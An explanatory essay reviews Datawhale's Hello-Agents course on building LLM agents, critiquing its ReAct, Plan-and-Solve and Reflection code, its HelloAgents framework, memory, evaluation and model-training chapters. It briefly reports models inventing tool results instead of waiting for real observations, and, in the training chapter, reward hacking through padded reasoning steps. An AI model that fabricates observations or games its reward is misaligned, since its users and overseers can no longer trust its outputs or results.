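# Hello-Agents: Datawhale's open course on building LLM agents from scratch

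## Why Datawhale started the course in 2025

Hello-Agents is a free course on building agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. Datawhale, a Chinese open-source community, wrote it first in Chinese and also offers it in English. The text, exercises and example code are in a public GitHub repository, which had about 86,500 stars by 9 November 2026, according to Star History's *datawhalechina/hello-agents*. Users star a repository to bookmark it, so the count measures interest in the course but not how many people have studied it.

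### Models, tools and agents

An LLM only learns from text and produces text, piece by piece. A bare model asked for today's weather in Beijing can only decline or guess, because it has no connection to a weather station or a website. A tool provides that connection. It is a function, with a name, a description and some code, that a program can run when the model outputs a request for it.

The course's opening chapter, *Introduction to Agents*, builds a small travel assistant. A user asks for today's weather in Beijing and a sight that would suit it. The programmer gives the model one tool that fetches the weather from a public service and another that takes a city and its weather and searches the web for attractions. The programmer also writes instructions that describe the tools and require each reply to contain a line of thought followed by a single action.

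In the first round, the model writes that it needs the weather and names the weather tool. Ordinary Python code picks the name out of the text, runs the function and appends the result (sunny, 26 degrees) to what the model will read next. In the second round, the model names the search tool, which returns the Summer Palace and the Great Wall. In the third, it writes its answer and the program stops, within the limit of five rounds. The model only writes text and never goes online itself.

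### Datawhale and its earlier agent courses

Datawhale started in 2018. Its motto is "for the learner", and the Chinese version adds a promise to grow alongside learners. In July 2026 it had 216 repositories on GitHub, many of them free tutorials. One explains the formulas in a Chinese machine-learning textbook, another translates Andrew Ng's LLM courses into Chinese, and a third, happy-llm, covers building a language model from scratch.

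People also study these materials in groups that Datawhale organises. The repository for the programming strand, *team learning program*, covers topics from Python, SQL and Linux to Scratch for young people. One blogger describes joining a group in *【学习笔记】李宏毅2019ML课程-Note1*, notes on a machine-learning course by the lecturer Li Hongyi. The blogger had taken the subject in graduate school but found at work that they had never learned or had forgotten some of the basics, and joined to study them with others.

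This programme covered agents before Hello-Agents. Datawhale's *agent-tutorial* accompanied a study activity on hands-on agent development, and its first exercise needs no code. The learner opens AgentFabric, a web page for making agents, types a description of a weather assistant that also draws pictures, and selects two tools. When asked about Guangzhou, the finished agent splits the request into a weather query and a drawing, and calls a tool for each. Later lessons use the mapping service Amap and ModelScope-Agent, a framework (a library of ready-made parts for agents), to build an assistant that plans a day's schedule.

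The tutorial prints the whole prompt for an example in which an agent renews a rented cloud server, so learners can see that both the tool description the model receives and the request it returns are text. The model adds a web address that nobody asked for, and the tutor tells readers to ignore it. The tutorial also includes a small game in which the player acts as the LLM, planning and calling the functions by hand.

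By January 2025 a second course, wow-agent, was running as group study, with numbered tasks, a teacher and a free key to a model. Its second task used LlamaIndex, an established library. The third used Zigent, an adaptation of a framework called AgentLite, and a learner who signs as 岁月月宝贝, in *Datawhale组队学习 wow-agent Task 3 Zigent搭建AI Agent*, wrote it up in detail. Participants built a search agent, then a debate in which a manager agent put questions to Confucius, Socrates and Aristotle in turn, then an agent that drafts a tutorial by writing the table of contents first and filling in the sections one at a time. (Asked whether the chicken or the egg came first, Socrates chose the chicken and Aristotle the egg.)

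The search agent malfunctioned for both the teacher and the learner. In the teacher's printed run, the tool's arguments ended up inside its name three times, and each time the program reported that no such action existed. The teacher remarked that the source code might need debugging. The learner's own run produced the right answer at once but then repeated it endlessly, and the learner decided to check later for an update from the teacher. Someone who had written the code between the model and the tool would at least have known where to look for the fault.

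### The case in the preface

Datawhale opens the new course with a complaint about a similar helplessness. Hello-Agents' *Preface* calls 2024 the year of the "battle of a hundred models", a nickname for the rush to release LLMs, and 2025 the "Year of Agents". According to the preface, developers were turning from training ever larger models to building applications on top of them, especially systems in which several agents divide up the work.

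Datawhale started the course because teaching had not kept up with new agent frameworks and applications, leaving what it calls "an extreme scarcity of systematic knowledge". Most tutorials, it writes, taught only how to call one particular framework. Learners came away "knowing how but not knowing why" and were at a loss when a task grew complicated. Datawhale's course therefore starts from the principles and has readers build the machinery themselves.

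The first half of this is hard to dispute. The second half is a factual claim about what was available, but Datawhale provides no survey and names no tutorial that falls short. Its own earlier courses partly fit the description because both relied on particular frameworks, although agent-tutorial also explained what passes between the program and the model.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code for machine learning, was already running a free course on agents almost seven months before Hello-Agents had a repository. Burtenshaw (2025) announced the course on 15 January 2025. *Update README.md with details about the course* set out a plan to start on 2 February and release a unit every two weeks. By 11 February, Strick van Linschoten (2025) reported in *Starting the Hugging Face Agents course* that he had read the first unit.

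Hugging Face's course was also systematic. The syllabus in *Welcome to the AI Agents Course* begins with the fundamentals, then covers three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex), practical uses, and a final assignment in which students' agents compete on a benchmark. Bonus units cover training a model to call functions, monitoring and evaluating agents, and playing Pokémon. Certificates are free. The claim of scarcity doesn't fully hold even for Chinese-language material, because wow-agent was already available in Chinese and Hugging Face has a Chinese version of its first unit, *智能体简介 (Introduction to Agents)*.

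Hugging Face even shares the objection to teaching by framework. In *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the first unit, the course team calls the course "framework-agnostic" and builds a weather agent in plain Python before introducing any agent library. If the model isn't stopped, it writes its request for London's weather and then invents the reply, a partly cloudy 12°C, without any function having run. The team fixes this by stopping the model just before the result, running the function, pasting in the real output and letting the model resume. Hello-Agents guards against the same fault in its travel assistant by cutting off whatever the model writes after its first action.

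So "extreme scarcity" is an overstatement. But the Hugging Face lesson is short, and the learner does most of the agent's work by hand, because no code reads the model's request and no loop runs the agent for another round. After showing how tedious this is, the lesson switches to smolagents. Hello-Agents has a working loop in its first chapter and returns to the subject at length in its fourth. In the seventh, readers write their own framework, called HelloAgents. The comparison supports a narrower version of Datawhale's claim: a learner who wanted to keep building without a ready-made library would soon have run out of material in Hugging Face's course. A single comparison can't show whether another course already met that need.

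### Workflows and AI-native agents

Datawhale also wanted to teach people to build "AI-native" agents, in which the LLM decides how the work proceeds. The introduction to *Hello-Agents* describes this as one of two schools of agent development. The other uses platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n, where users assemble applications from blocks on a screen with little or no programming. Datawhale regards these applications as conventional software that follows a set process and uses an LLM to handle data.

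*Introduction to Agents* uses an expense claim as its example of a workflow. An employee submits a form, and a department manager approves anything under 500 yuan. Larger claims also go to the chief financial officer. The finance department then pays. Every branch is fixed in advance. The travel assistant's code has no such branches linking, for example, sunshine to the Summer Palace, and the model can propose a museum instead if it rains.

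This distinction between two ways of controlling a program is clear and useful, but it works less well for sorting products into two schools, and most of the counterexamples come from the course itself. Its list of "autonomous collaborators" includes MetaGPT and CrewAI, frameworks that imitate a company in which each agent has preset duties and follows a standard procedure. The list also includes LangGraph, where the programmer lays out the agent's run as a flowchart of states, with branches, loops and places for a human to step in, even if a model makes some of the choices.

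The travel assistant also has less freedom than it appears to. Its search tool requires the weather as an input, so the model has to look up the weather first, and the user's request already puts the two steps in that order. Much of the planning was therefore done before the model wrote anything. The distinction is also unclear for the platforms. AgentFabric required no code, but the model still divided up the task and picked the tools, and the fifth chapter of Datawhale's course presents Coze, Dify and n8n as places to build agents.

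It seems better to ask which decisions in a program the model makes and which the programmer has already made. Strick van Linschoten thought of this as a spectrum from fixed chains of steps, through a model that calls tools in a loop, to agents that write and run their own code and can do almost anything. Agents of the last kind were the worrying ones for an engineer who has to deliver something dependable. The AI-native agents Datawhale prefers are a reasonable subject for a course, but that doesn't make them the better choice for a business.

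One of the chapter's exercises partly reflects this. An online shop can handle refunds by fixed rules, or let an agent read the policy, weigh the customer's history and decide. Readers must explain when each approach is preferable and whether an "Approach C" could combine them. One possible answer is to let rules settle routine claims and pass unusual ones to an agent, with a person approving large refunds. Much practical work combines the two approaches, though neither school has a name for the combination.

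### Authors, readers and contents

The repository dates from 7 September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Chen Sizhou, who leads the project, started it with Sun Tao and Jiang Shufan. Chen did most of the work, writing and proofreading the full text. Sun, who also belongs to the agent-research community CAMEL-AI, contributed to the ninth chapter, and Jiang designed the exercises. Datawhale credits other contributors with the chapter on low-code platforms and one of the case studies.

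They wrote for developers, students and self-taught learners who know basic Python and have some idea of what an LLM is, for instance how to call one from a program. Hugging Face asks for much the same. Neither course expects a background in algorithms or in training models. Hello-Agents has sixteen chapters in five parts:

| Part | Chapters | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamentals | 1–3 | What agents are, their history, how LLMs work |
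| 2. Building an agent | 4–7 | Classic patterns, low-code platforms, existing frameworks, a framework of the reader's own |
| 3. Advanced topics | 8–12 | Memory and retrieval, choosing what text the model sees, communication protocols, model training, evaluation |
| 4. Case studies | 13–15 | A travel assistant, a research agent, a simulated town |
| 5. Final project | 16 | A multi-agent application of the reader's own |

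Two of the sixteen chapters teach readers to use existing platforms and frameworks, despite the criticism of framework tutorials. They come just before the chapter in which readers build their own framework, so that readers have seen a few finished designs before they attempt one.

The course is free to read, online or as a PDF. To run the examples, learners need their own access to a model, either through a paid service or on their own machine, and the travel assistant also needs a key for its search service. The course's Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and adapt the material with credit, provided that they don't do so commercially and that they release adaptations on the same terms. Datawhale calls the course open source, though in software that term normally implies that commercial use is allowed. The ban on commercial use evidently came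 from a practical worry, since Datawhale also put its own watermark on the PDF to stop marketing accounts from adding theirs and selling the file to beginners.

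## The first agents readers build: Chapter 4, September 2025

After two chapters on the history of agents and how LLMs work, readers program three well-known agent patterns in *Chapter 4*: ReAct, Plan-and-Solve and Reflection. Each comes with a worked example and the printed output of a run.

Datawhale grants that frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex save a lot of engineering work, but gives three reasons for readers to write these agents themselves. The first, repeated from the preface, is that people learn to use a framework without knowing why it works. The second is that frameworks handle problems out of sight that a designer ought to face at least once, such as extracting an instruction from the model's text, retrying a failed tool or breaking an endless loop. The third is that someone who understands the parts can change them when the standard ones don't fit. The second reason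 is the most convincing, partly because the chapter's own code has such problems.

Readers install a few small libraries for contacting a model, loading keys from a file and searching the web. Everything else is ordinary Python, starting with a class called HelloAgentsLLM that sends text to a model and collects the reply. The class works with any service that follows OpenAI's interface.

### ReAct

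Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in 2022. Datawhale says earlier methods either had a model reason in writing without access to the outside world, which left it prone to making up facts, or had it act without planning. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. A programming book published by Manning describes it as "a way of designing agents", not a framework.

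At step t, the model π receives the question q and all the earlier actions a, each with its observation o, the result that the tool returned. The model produces a thought th and the next action:

(thₜ, aₜ) = π(q, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁))

The tool T carries out the action and returns a new observation:

oₜ = T(aₜ)

The first formula leaves out earlier thoughts, and the code drops them too. In the second round, the model's input includes the earlier search and its result, but not the thought that led to the search.

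The program in *Chapter 4* runs much the same loop as the travel assistant in the first chapter:

1. Fill a prompt template with the tool descriptions, the question and the history so far.
2. Send the prompt to the model at temperature 0, the setting that makes replies most repeatable.
3. Extract the text after "Thought:" and "Action:" using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text.
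4. If the action begins with "Finish", return the answer inside the square brackets and stop. Otherwise, find the tool that the action names and run it on the text in the brackets.
5. Add the action and the observation to the history and start again, for at most five rounds.

The example question is about Huawei's latest phone and its main selling points. The agent's only tool is a web search through SerpApi, which supplies Google results as data. The search returns Google's direct answer if there is one, and otherwise the titles and summaries of the first three results.

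In the first round, the model wrote that the answer might lie outside its knowledge, and called the search tool. The first result, from Huawei's website, listed the Mate XTs, the Pura 80 Pro+ and the Pocket 2. The second was an article on the best-value Huawei phones of 2025, whose summary didn't name any phones. The third, a buying guide, described the Mate 70 and Pura 70 series as the latest flagships. In the second round, the model wrote that the question of which phone was newest "needs further confirmation", but then finished by answering that the latest phones "may be" the Pura 80 Pro+ or the Mate 70.

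The run shows that the loop works mechanically, but Datawhale is too generous in concluding that it "fully demonstrates" ReAct's power on time-sensitive questions. Datawhale notes that both phones did belong to Huawei's latest flagship series on 8 September 2025, when it wrote the passage. But the question was about one phone, and the agent offered two candidates. It also never returned to the Mate XTs, which came first in the list from Huawei's own site. Datawhale's main argument for ReAct over a fixed plan is that a disappointing result can lead to a better search. Here the model identified the gap and stopped, although it had three rounds left, enough to search for release dates.

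### Where the ReAct code breaks

The program is most fragile where its code has to parse the model's text. The prompt instructs the model to end with `Finish[final answer]`, but the next line requires `finish(answer="...")` instead. The code accepts only the first format, which the model happened to use in the printed run.

If the model had followed the later instruction exactly, the code wouldn't have recognised the lower-case "finish" as an ending. It couldn't have read it as a tool call either, because the pattern for tools expects a square bracket. The program would then have moved on to the next round. The printed listing has only a comment where it should handle a badly formed action, so unless readers write that part themselves, nothing is added to the history. The model then gets an identical prompt and, at temperature 0, will probably give an identical reply. After five rounds, the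 user would still have received no answer, although the model had given one each time. The same failure would occur if the model copied the backticks (the marks programmers put around code) that surround Finish[final answer] in the prompt.

Longer answers fail in another way. In Python's regular expressions, a dot normally matches any character except a line break, so the pattern that captures the action stops at the end of the line. If the model writes its final answer as a list, the code keeps "Finish[" and the first line, finds no closing bracket and crashes. If that line contains a closing bracket, say from a citation marked [1], the program returns the answer cut off at that point, which is arguably worse because there is no error message.

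Models also depart from a format for no obvious reason. In *For lesson 1*, a forum post at the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, a learner described trying a different model with the company's hand-built ReAct agent. The model wrote "### Action:" as a heading, put the action on the next line and didn't pause where it should have. Datawhale's pattern requires a space and then the action immediately after the colon, so its program would have found no action and ended the run.

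LangChain, a mature framework, has had similar trouble. A change titled *Update regex in output parser* removed the same one-line limit from one of its parsers, and the accompanying test uses several lines of Python as input. LangChain's ReAct parser also accepts tool input that spans several lines, and it raises an error if a reply contains both an action and a final answer.

The fix needs little more than a flag on the pattern, but adding that flag throughout Datawhale's code would create a new bug. If the model invents an observation after its action, as the model in Hugging Face's weather lesson did, the one-line limit discards the invented text. The flag would remove that limit, so that text could end up in the search query.

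It is unclear how much of this Datawhale has since corrected. An automatic summary of its code from April 2026 shows a ReAct prompt that offers only Finish[...], which removes the contradiction, but the summary doesn't include the patterns used to parse the reply. As of June 2026, Datawhale had last changed the chapter's text on 2 May, when it revised the code that receives the model's reply but not the parser. The program is worth testing with a two-line answer before use.

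The chapter does give readers ways to discover the weakness. It advises them to debug by printing the full prompt and the model's raw reply, which would soon expose either fault, and one exercise asks them to list ways the parsing could fail and find a sturdier method. A learner posting as matrixcloud on Datawhale's discussion board suggested a strict format such as JSON or XML. Developers have largely moved in that direction. Alibaba Cloud's *2026年的 ReAct Agent架构解析*, a developer's article on ReAct in 2026, describes text parsing as tolerable in a demonstration but full of problems in production, and recommends function calling, in which the model returns its tool calls as structured data.

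### Plan-and-Solve

ReAct chooses one step at a time, and Datawhale warns that without an overall plan it can settle on a poor approach or get stuck in a loop. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes the whole plan first. Lei Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way of prompting a model, not as a design for agents with tools. They wanted to improve on chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Datawhale says chain-of-thought tends to go off track in long problems.

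*Chapter 4* splits the work between two prompts. The planner turns the question q into a plan P, a list of n steps:

P = π_plan(q)

The executor then works through the list. For each step i it receives the question, the whole plan and the results s of the earlier steps:

sᵢ = π_solve(q, P, (s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

The last result, sₙ, is the answer. The model must write its plan as a Python list between two markers, and the program reads the list as data without running it as code. If the program can't read the list, it reports that it has no valid plan and stops, which is a cleaner failure than the crash in the ReAct program.

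Datawhale deliberately leaves tools out of its example, which is an arithmetic problem. A shop sells 15 apples on Monday, twice as many on Tuesday, and 5 fewer on Wednesday than on Tuesday, and the task is to find the total. The planner returned four steps, the last of which included "15 + 30 + 25 = 70". The executor made one call for each step and returned 15, 30, 25 and 70.

The planner had therefore solved the problem before the executor began, and the first of the run's five calls was enough. Every step ended in its own result, which the executor only had to copy. The planner had already written "15 × 2 = 30" into the second step, so the executor could have given the same reply with no history. Datawhale nevertheless cites that step, which used Monday's 15, as evidence that results pass correctly from one step to the next. A fairer test would forbid the planner to calculate, so that a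 step read "double Monday's sales" and the executor had to find Monday's figure among the earlier results.

The example also doesn't test the pattern's main weakness, which is that the plan is fixed, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If a call to the model fails, the program records an empty result and continues to the next step. As an exercise, Datawhale asks readers to design an agent that can revise its plan as it goes. It also asks which pattern would suit booking a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai. matrixcloud chose ReAct because flights can sell out after the plan is made.

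### Reflection

The ReAct and Plan-and-Solve programs stop at their first answer. Reflection adds a review, much as a person might proofread a draft. Datawhale gives as one source Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model writes a first draft O₀, and then each round produces feedback F and a new draft:

Fᵢ = π_reflect(task, Oᵢ)

Oᵢ₊₁ = π_refine(task, Oᵢ, Fᵢ)

The code for *Chapter 4* uses a single model for every role, with a different prompt for each. The model first writes a Python function, as a programmer, that finds all the prime numbers between 1 and n. It then looks for a faster algorithm as an "extremely strict" reviewer, and revises the function as the programmer again.

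The reviewer objected that the first draft tested each number separately by trial division, which takes time proportional to n√n. It recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which takes the primes in order and crosses out their multiples, in time proportional to n log log n. When n is one million, n√n is a billion and n log log n is under three million. The model rewrote the function as a sieve. In the second round, the reviewer mentioned two ways to save memory but called neither generally necessary, and wrote "no improvement needed", which stopped the program.

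The improvement is real, and the final function is correct. But Datawhale says the case "fully proves" the value of a well-designed Reflection mechanism, and the reviewer had a good deal of help. Its prompt gives, as an example of useful advice, "using sieve method instead of trial division". That is the solution to this very task. The reviewer also attached improved code to its feedback, so the programmer may have had little left to do but copy it. To find out whether the model can spot a better algorithm unaided, a reader would have to delete the hint and run the program again. (Datawhale also predicts a recursive first draft that could be sped up by saving earlier results, which sounds more like an exercise on Fibonacci numbers.)

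The program never runs the function it is improving. The reviewer only reads it, so a fast but incorrect version could pass. The program stops when the feedback contains the exact phrase "no improvement needed". Feedback such as "no further changes are necessary" would therefore trigger another revision, while "I cannot say that no improvement needed applies here" would end the work. If the phrase never appears, the program stops after a set number of rounds, three by default, and returns its last revision without review. An exercise has readers judge this stopping rule. matrixcloud called it not very reasonable and proposed scoring the work on several criteria while tracking time and the amount of text the model processes.

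Datawhale acknowledges that Reflection improves quality but takes more money and time. The cost rises roughly linearly with the number of rounds, not "exponentially" as Datawhale warns. Each full round adds two model calls, and the prompts needn't grow much because the program passes on only the latest draft and its feedback, even though it stores the whole exchange.

### How the patterns compare

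| Pattern | What the model decides | Model calls | Calls in the printed run | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The next action, and when to stop | One per round, at most five | 2, plus one search | Unreadable action; stopping too soon or going in circles |
| Plan-and-Solve | The list of steps, once | One for the plan and one per step | 5 | An early mistake carries through |
| Reflection | What to criticise, and when to stop | One for the draft and up to two per round, at most seven by default | 4 | A poor review; a stopping phrase that misfires |

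The three tasks were different, so the call counts can't be used to rank the patterns. But Plan-and-Solve isn't light when the plan has many steps, and its run needed more calls than the Reflection run. This weakens Datawhale's advice to choose the "lighter" ReAct or Plan-and-Solve when speed matters.

Only the ReAct program is clearly an agent. In the other two, the programmer fixes the order of work and the model fills in the content. Readers can add tools to either program, or combine the patterns, as another exercise suggests. matrixcloud sketched a coding agent that would plan with Plan-and-Solve, write each part with ReAct and review the result with Reflection.

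The printed runs are single demonstrations, so they can't show how often a pattern succeeds. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) provides some broader evidence. It tested ReAct and Reflexion, but not Plan-and-Solve, with eight models on nine tasks. Three of the models were ordinary LLMs, such as GPT-4o, and five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All eight are now far behind the best models, so the trends in the results matter more than the scores.

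Under ReAct, the best reasoning models were much better at planning than the ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 produced a correct plan 94% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91%, while the ordinary models scored 20%, 20% and 60%. But two other reasoning models scored only 19% and 0%. On choosing a tool and filling in its inputs correctly, the ordinary models scored between 83% and 89%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 16%. Zhou and colleagues looked at the outputs and concluded that these two tended to make up data when no live result was available, instead of waiting for the real observations that ReAct relies on.

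Reflexion scored higher than ReAct in 66 of the 72 comparisons and the same in five. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for selecting tools, which fell from 62% to 18%. This may be a misprint, since the other seven models all rose to between 71% and 78%. Zhou and colleagues write that the reasoning models gained less than the ordinary ones, perhaps because they already check their own work. But in their figures the reasoning models gained slightly more on average, about 15 points compared with 13. The claim does hold in planning for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had less room to improve.

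These gains support the Reflection program in *Chapter 4* less than the similar names suggest. Reflexion scores each attempt, turns the score into written criticism and tries the task again. Datawhale's reviewer has no score and judges the code by reading it. Some of Reflexion's advantage may also come from having more attempts. To bring the program closer to Reflexion, a reader could start by running each draft on a few known primes, timing it and giving the reviewer the results.

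Better reasoning also took longer. Under ReAct, even the fastest reasoning model took more than twice as long per task as the slowest ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues got the best results when an ordinary model acted and a reasoning model reviewed. In one of Datawhale's exercises, readers consider almost the same division, with a faster model for the draft and a stronger one for the review. They can try it with only a small change to the program, because the drafting and reviewing prompts are already separate.

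## From single agents to a framework, autumn 2025 to 2026

The programs from Chapter 4 are separate scripts, each with its own loop, prompts and history. Before combining them, readers build agents on the platforms Coze, Dify and n8n in Chapter 5, and write applications with the frameworks AutoGen, AgentScope and LangGraph in Chapter 6. In *Chapter 7 Building Your Agent Framework*, they write HelloAgents, the framework they use for the rest of the course.

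Datawhale complains that existing frameworks make beginners learn many concepts before doing anything simple, change often enough to break working code, hide their logic, and depend on many other packages. HelloAgents depends on little beyond OpenAI's Python library, and Datawhale wants anyone with some programming experience to be able to understand all of it.

### The parts of the framework

The model interface extends the HelloAgentsLLM class from Chapter 4, so readers no longer have to look up the settings for each model service. The class identifies the service from the name under which the reader stored the API key, then from the web address, then from the key's format. For instance, a local address ending in 11434 indicates Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine.

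This detection can select the wrong service. The guide to HelloAgents recommends four general settings: model, key, address and time limit. But if the computer also has a key stored under OpenAI's name, perhaps from an earlier project, the printed code selects OpenAI and uses that key, while keeping the address from the general settings. A reader who meant to use another company's model would send that company their OpenAI key, and the request would presumably fail.

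A Message class stores each piece of the conversation with its time and one of four roles (user, assistant, system or tool), and converts it to the format that OpenAI's interface expects. An Agent base class holds an agent's name, model, instructions, settings and conversation so far. New agents inherit all this, so readers only have to write a run method, which takes a request and returns an answer. ReAct, Plan-and-Solve and Reflection become agents of this kind, alongside a simpler one called SimpleAgent.

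The tool registry lists the available tools, produces their descriptions for the prompt and runs whichever one the model selects. Readers can register a prepared tool or an ordinary Python function. Datawhale's slogan is "everything is a tool", and memory, document search and even model training plug into the framework in the same way. This design is easy to learn, but it stretches the meaning of "tool", because in the training chapter the reader's own script starts the training, not a call from a model.

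SimpleAgent still finds tool calls by searching the model's text, looking for a marker in square brackets that contains the tool's name and inputs. Unlike the pattern in Chapter 4, the new one can read inputs that run over several lines, but the code misreads some inputs that contain equals signs or commas. It treats any equals sign as the divider between an input's name and its value, so a search for "E=mc2 meaning" reaches the search tool as an input called E, with no query. When there are several inputs, the code splits them at commas and drops any piece without an equals sign, so a request for "museum, temple" in Beijing searches only for museums.

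### A version for each stage of the course

Datawhale released HelloAgents in stages that match the chapters. A learner who installs version 0.1.1 gets the code that Chapter 7 describes and nothing from later chapters. They can rewrite one part and use the chapter's test files to check it. The release notes of HelloAgents (2026) give the later stages:

| Version | Released | Chapter | Main change |
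|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.1 | By early October 2025 | 7 | The core framework |
| 0.2.1 | 9 October 2025 | 10 | Communication protocols |
| 0.2.2 and 0.2.3 | 11 October 2025 | 12 | Evaluation |
| 0.2.4 | 13 October 2025 | 13 | Bug fixes |
| 0.2.5 | 18 October 2025 | 11 | Model training |
| 0.2.6 | 19 October 2025 | 9 | Tools for taking notes and working with files |
| 0.2.7 | 23 October 2025 | 9 | Context builder and bug fixes |
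| 0.2.8 | 26 October 2025 | 14 | Tracking of tool calls |
| 0.2.9 | 13 February 2026 | All | Stable edition for learners |

The version numbers don't follow the order of the chapters, so readers need the exact version for the chapter they have reached. Chapter 7 gives a command that installs exactly 0.1.1. The command in the notes for 0.2.8 is meant to install that version or newer, but it omits the quotation marks it needs. On Mac or Linux, the terminal therefore treats the "greater than" sign as an instruction to save output to a file, and the installer fetches the newest version.

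### Memory, context and protocols

A model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to send it any information it needs each time. In Chapter 8, readers build a memory for their agents. An automatic summary of Datawhale's code lists four types, named after kinds of human memory. Semantic memory stores facts, such as a user's profession, and episodic memory stores events, such as the day the user finished their first AI project. Each entry has an importance score. The chapter also covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches documents for passages related to a question and adds the best ones to the prompt.

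Memories and documents soon outgrow the context, the text a model can take in at once. The ContextBuilder in Chapter 9 gathers candidate passages, selects some, arranges them and compresses the result. The sample settings limit it to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and reserve a fifth of them for instructions. It gives relevance a weight of 0.7 and recency 0.3, so an old note can rank above a recent but less relevant one.

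Chapter 10 covers protocols, shared formats that save programmers from writing a new connection for every tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed, a program called a server lists its tools in a standard form, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. A second protocol, A2A, connects agents to one another. In the release notes' example, the reviewing agent contains no model and replies "looks good!" to everything. A third, ANP, helps agents find each other on a network, and the developers describe their version as conceptual and for teaching.

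### Training a small model

In *Chapter 11 Agentic-RL*, readers train the model itself. Datawhale finds the debugging tedious here, so readers use Hugging Face's ready-made training library, TRL, through a single HelloAgents tool. They train Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fits on an ordinary graphics card. They use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

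Readers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives problems x with full written solutions y, and training adjusts its parameters θ to make those solutions more probable, by minimising

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

This mainly teaches the format of numbered steps followed by a final answer. To save memory, readers use LoRA, a method that leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction to it, BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 table W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Datawhale estimates that three passes through the data take 30 to 60 minutes on a card with 8 GB of memory.

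Reinforcement learning comes next, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model now gets only the question and writes several answers. A function that has the correct result gives each answer a reward r, and GRPO subtracts the group's average:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

In Datawhale's example, four answers to 48 + 24 receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0.8. The last answer is correct but wordy. The average is 0.7, so the relative rewards are 0.3, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its state after SFT. If all four answers were wrong, every relative reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, which is one reason to do SFT first.

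Datawhale provides three reward functions. The accuracy reward is 1 for the right number and 0 otherwise. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 for each character beyond a target, so a correct answer of 500 characters scores 0.7 if the target is 200. The step reward adds 0.1 for each reasoning step, so a correct answer in three steps scores 1.3. Datawhale warns of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designer wanted, and notes that the step reward may encourage padding. Combining all three rewards, as Datawhale suggests, doesn't prevent padding. At the default values, an extra step adds 0.1 and 100 extra characters subtract 0.1, so a pointless step still raises the score if it is shorter than 100 characters.

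Despite the chapter's title, the exercise doesn't really train an agent, because the maths model calls no tools and writes each answer in one go. Datawhale defines agentic training as training on tasks where the model takes several actions and sees the result of each. Its example is an agent that reviews the code in a GitHub repository and earns separate rewards for fetching the file list, reading the code, analysing it and writing the report.

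According to Datawhale, an accuracy of 40–50% on GSM8K is normal for such a small model after SFT, and reinforcement learning can raise it to 60–70%. Datawhale prints no log of a run that reached these figures, and the sample results it does print can't have come from the code beside them. One sample lists 18 "reasoning errors" among 76 mistakes, although the sorting code never assigns that label. Another gives an accuracy of 78.50% on 85 easy problems, but 66 correct answers would make 77.65% and 67 would make 78.82%. Datawhale labels both as output examples, but invented numbers can't support the conclusions it draws from them, that the model's arithmetic needs work and that SFT was effective.

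Readers can get real figures by running the evaluation code. They should look at the SFT score before continuing, because the full training script sets a 40% minimum for that stage but never checks whether the score meets it.

Chapter 12 introduces broader tests, including some that involve tools. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs, and has 200 cases in which it should call none. GAIA has 466 questions for general assistants at three levels of difficulty. Readers also learn to have one model grade maths problems that another has written. The quick examples for BFCL and GAIA in the release notes use five questions each, which is enough to check that the code runs, but a single lucky answer raises the score by 20 percentage points.

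### The travel assistant

The small travel assistant from the first chapter returns as a web application in *Chapter 13 Intelligent Travel Assistant* (2025). A user enters a city, dates, preferences and a budget, and receives a daily plan with a map, weather and costs, which they can edit and export. Four agents do the work: one each for attractions, weather and hotels, and a planner. A request for a trip to Beijing with historical sights goes through these steps:

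1. The server checks the form and passes it to the agents' program.
2. The attraction agent's model writes a tool call with the keyword "attraction" and the city. HelloAgents sends the call to a local MCP server, which queries the mapping service Amap and returns names and addresses, starting with the Forbidden City and the Temple of Heaven. The model writes these up.
3. The weather agent runs its own search in the same way, followed by the hotel agent.
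4. The planner, which has no tools, receives the form and the three replies and writes the whole plan as structured data.
5. The program checks the plan's format, the server adds photographs from the website Unsplash, and the browser displays the result.

This is closer to a workflow than to an AI-native agent under Datawhale's distinction, because the programmer fixes the order of the steps and each search agent's instructions specify almost exactly the call it should make.

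Datawhale's case for four agents is also weaker than it looks. Datawhale says SimpleAgent can use only one tool per run, but the version readers write in Chapter 7 can use several. It rejects a single ReAct agent as slow because three searches would take at least three model calls, one after another, but the four agents make seven, also one after another. Each search takes one call to request it and another to write up the results, and the planner takes one more. A reader could at least run the three searches at the same time, since they don't depend on each other. Datawhale's better argument is that short, separate prompts are easier to correct than one long one.

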